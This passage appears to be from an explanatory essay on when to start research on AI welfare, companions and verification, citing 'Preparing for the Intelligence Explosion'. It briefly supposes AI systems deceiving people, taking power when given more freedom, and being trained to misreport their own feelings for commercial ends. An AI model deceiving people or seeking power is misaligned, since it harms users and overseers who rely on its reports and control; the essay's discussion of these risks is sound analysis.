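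Those who want research on AI feelings to start now worry about habits that become hard to change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two commercial pressures that could settle what people believe about AI feelings before anyone has studied the question. Companies that sell AI companions benefit if their AI seems to have feelings, whether or not it does, while companies that sell AI workers benefit if theirs denies having feelings or says it enjoys serving people.

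Acting early could also go wrong. If every copy of an AI had a vote, whoever made the most copies would win elections. Giving AI systems more freedom could make it easier for them to take power, though it might also give them less reason to deceive people. The best early steps are therefore ones that need few resources and can be reversed, such as keeping old models and not training a model to give a fixed answer about its own feelings. Decisions about votes and property can wait, because they would be much harder to reverse.

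### What would change the order

A validated early indicator could move a question far down the table. If several trials showed that attachment after one month reliably predicted harm after two years, researchers could test a new AI companion in a month and would no longer have to start years ahead.

A nearer deadline usually moves a question up the list, until the deadline is too close for any study to finish in time. If a government had to decide about AI companions in six months, the two-year study would finish too late to help, even if it started tomorrow. The government could set a temporary limit and start the study anyway, so that it has evidence when the limit expires.

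How early work on a question must start also depends on which ways of answering it people will accept. Two governments that agreed to open their data centres could begin verification in weeks, instead of waiting up to five years for new chips. Most of alignment theory could join the experiments that can wait if AI became much better at judging conceptual arguments and people could confirm this on questions with known answers.
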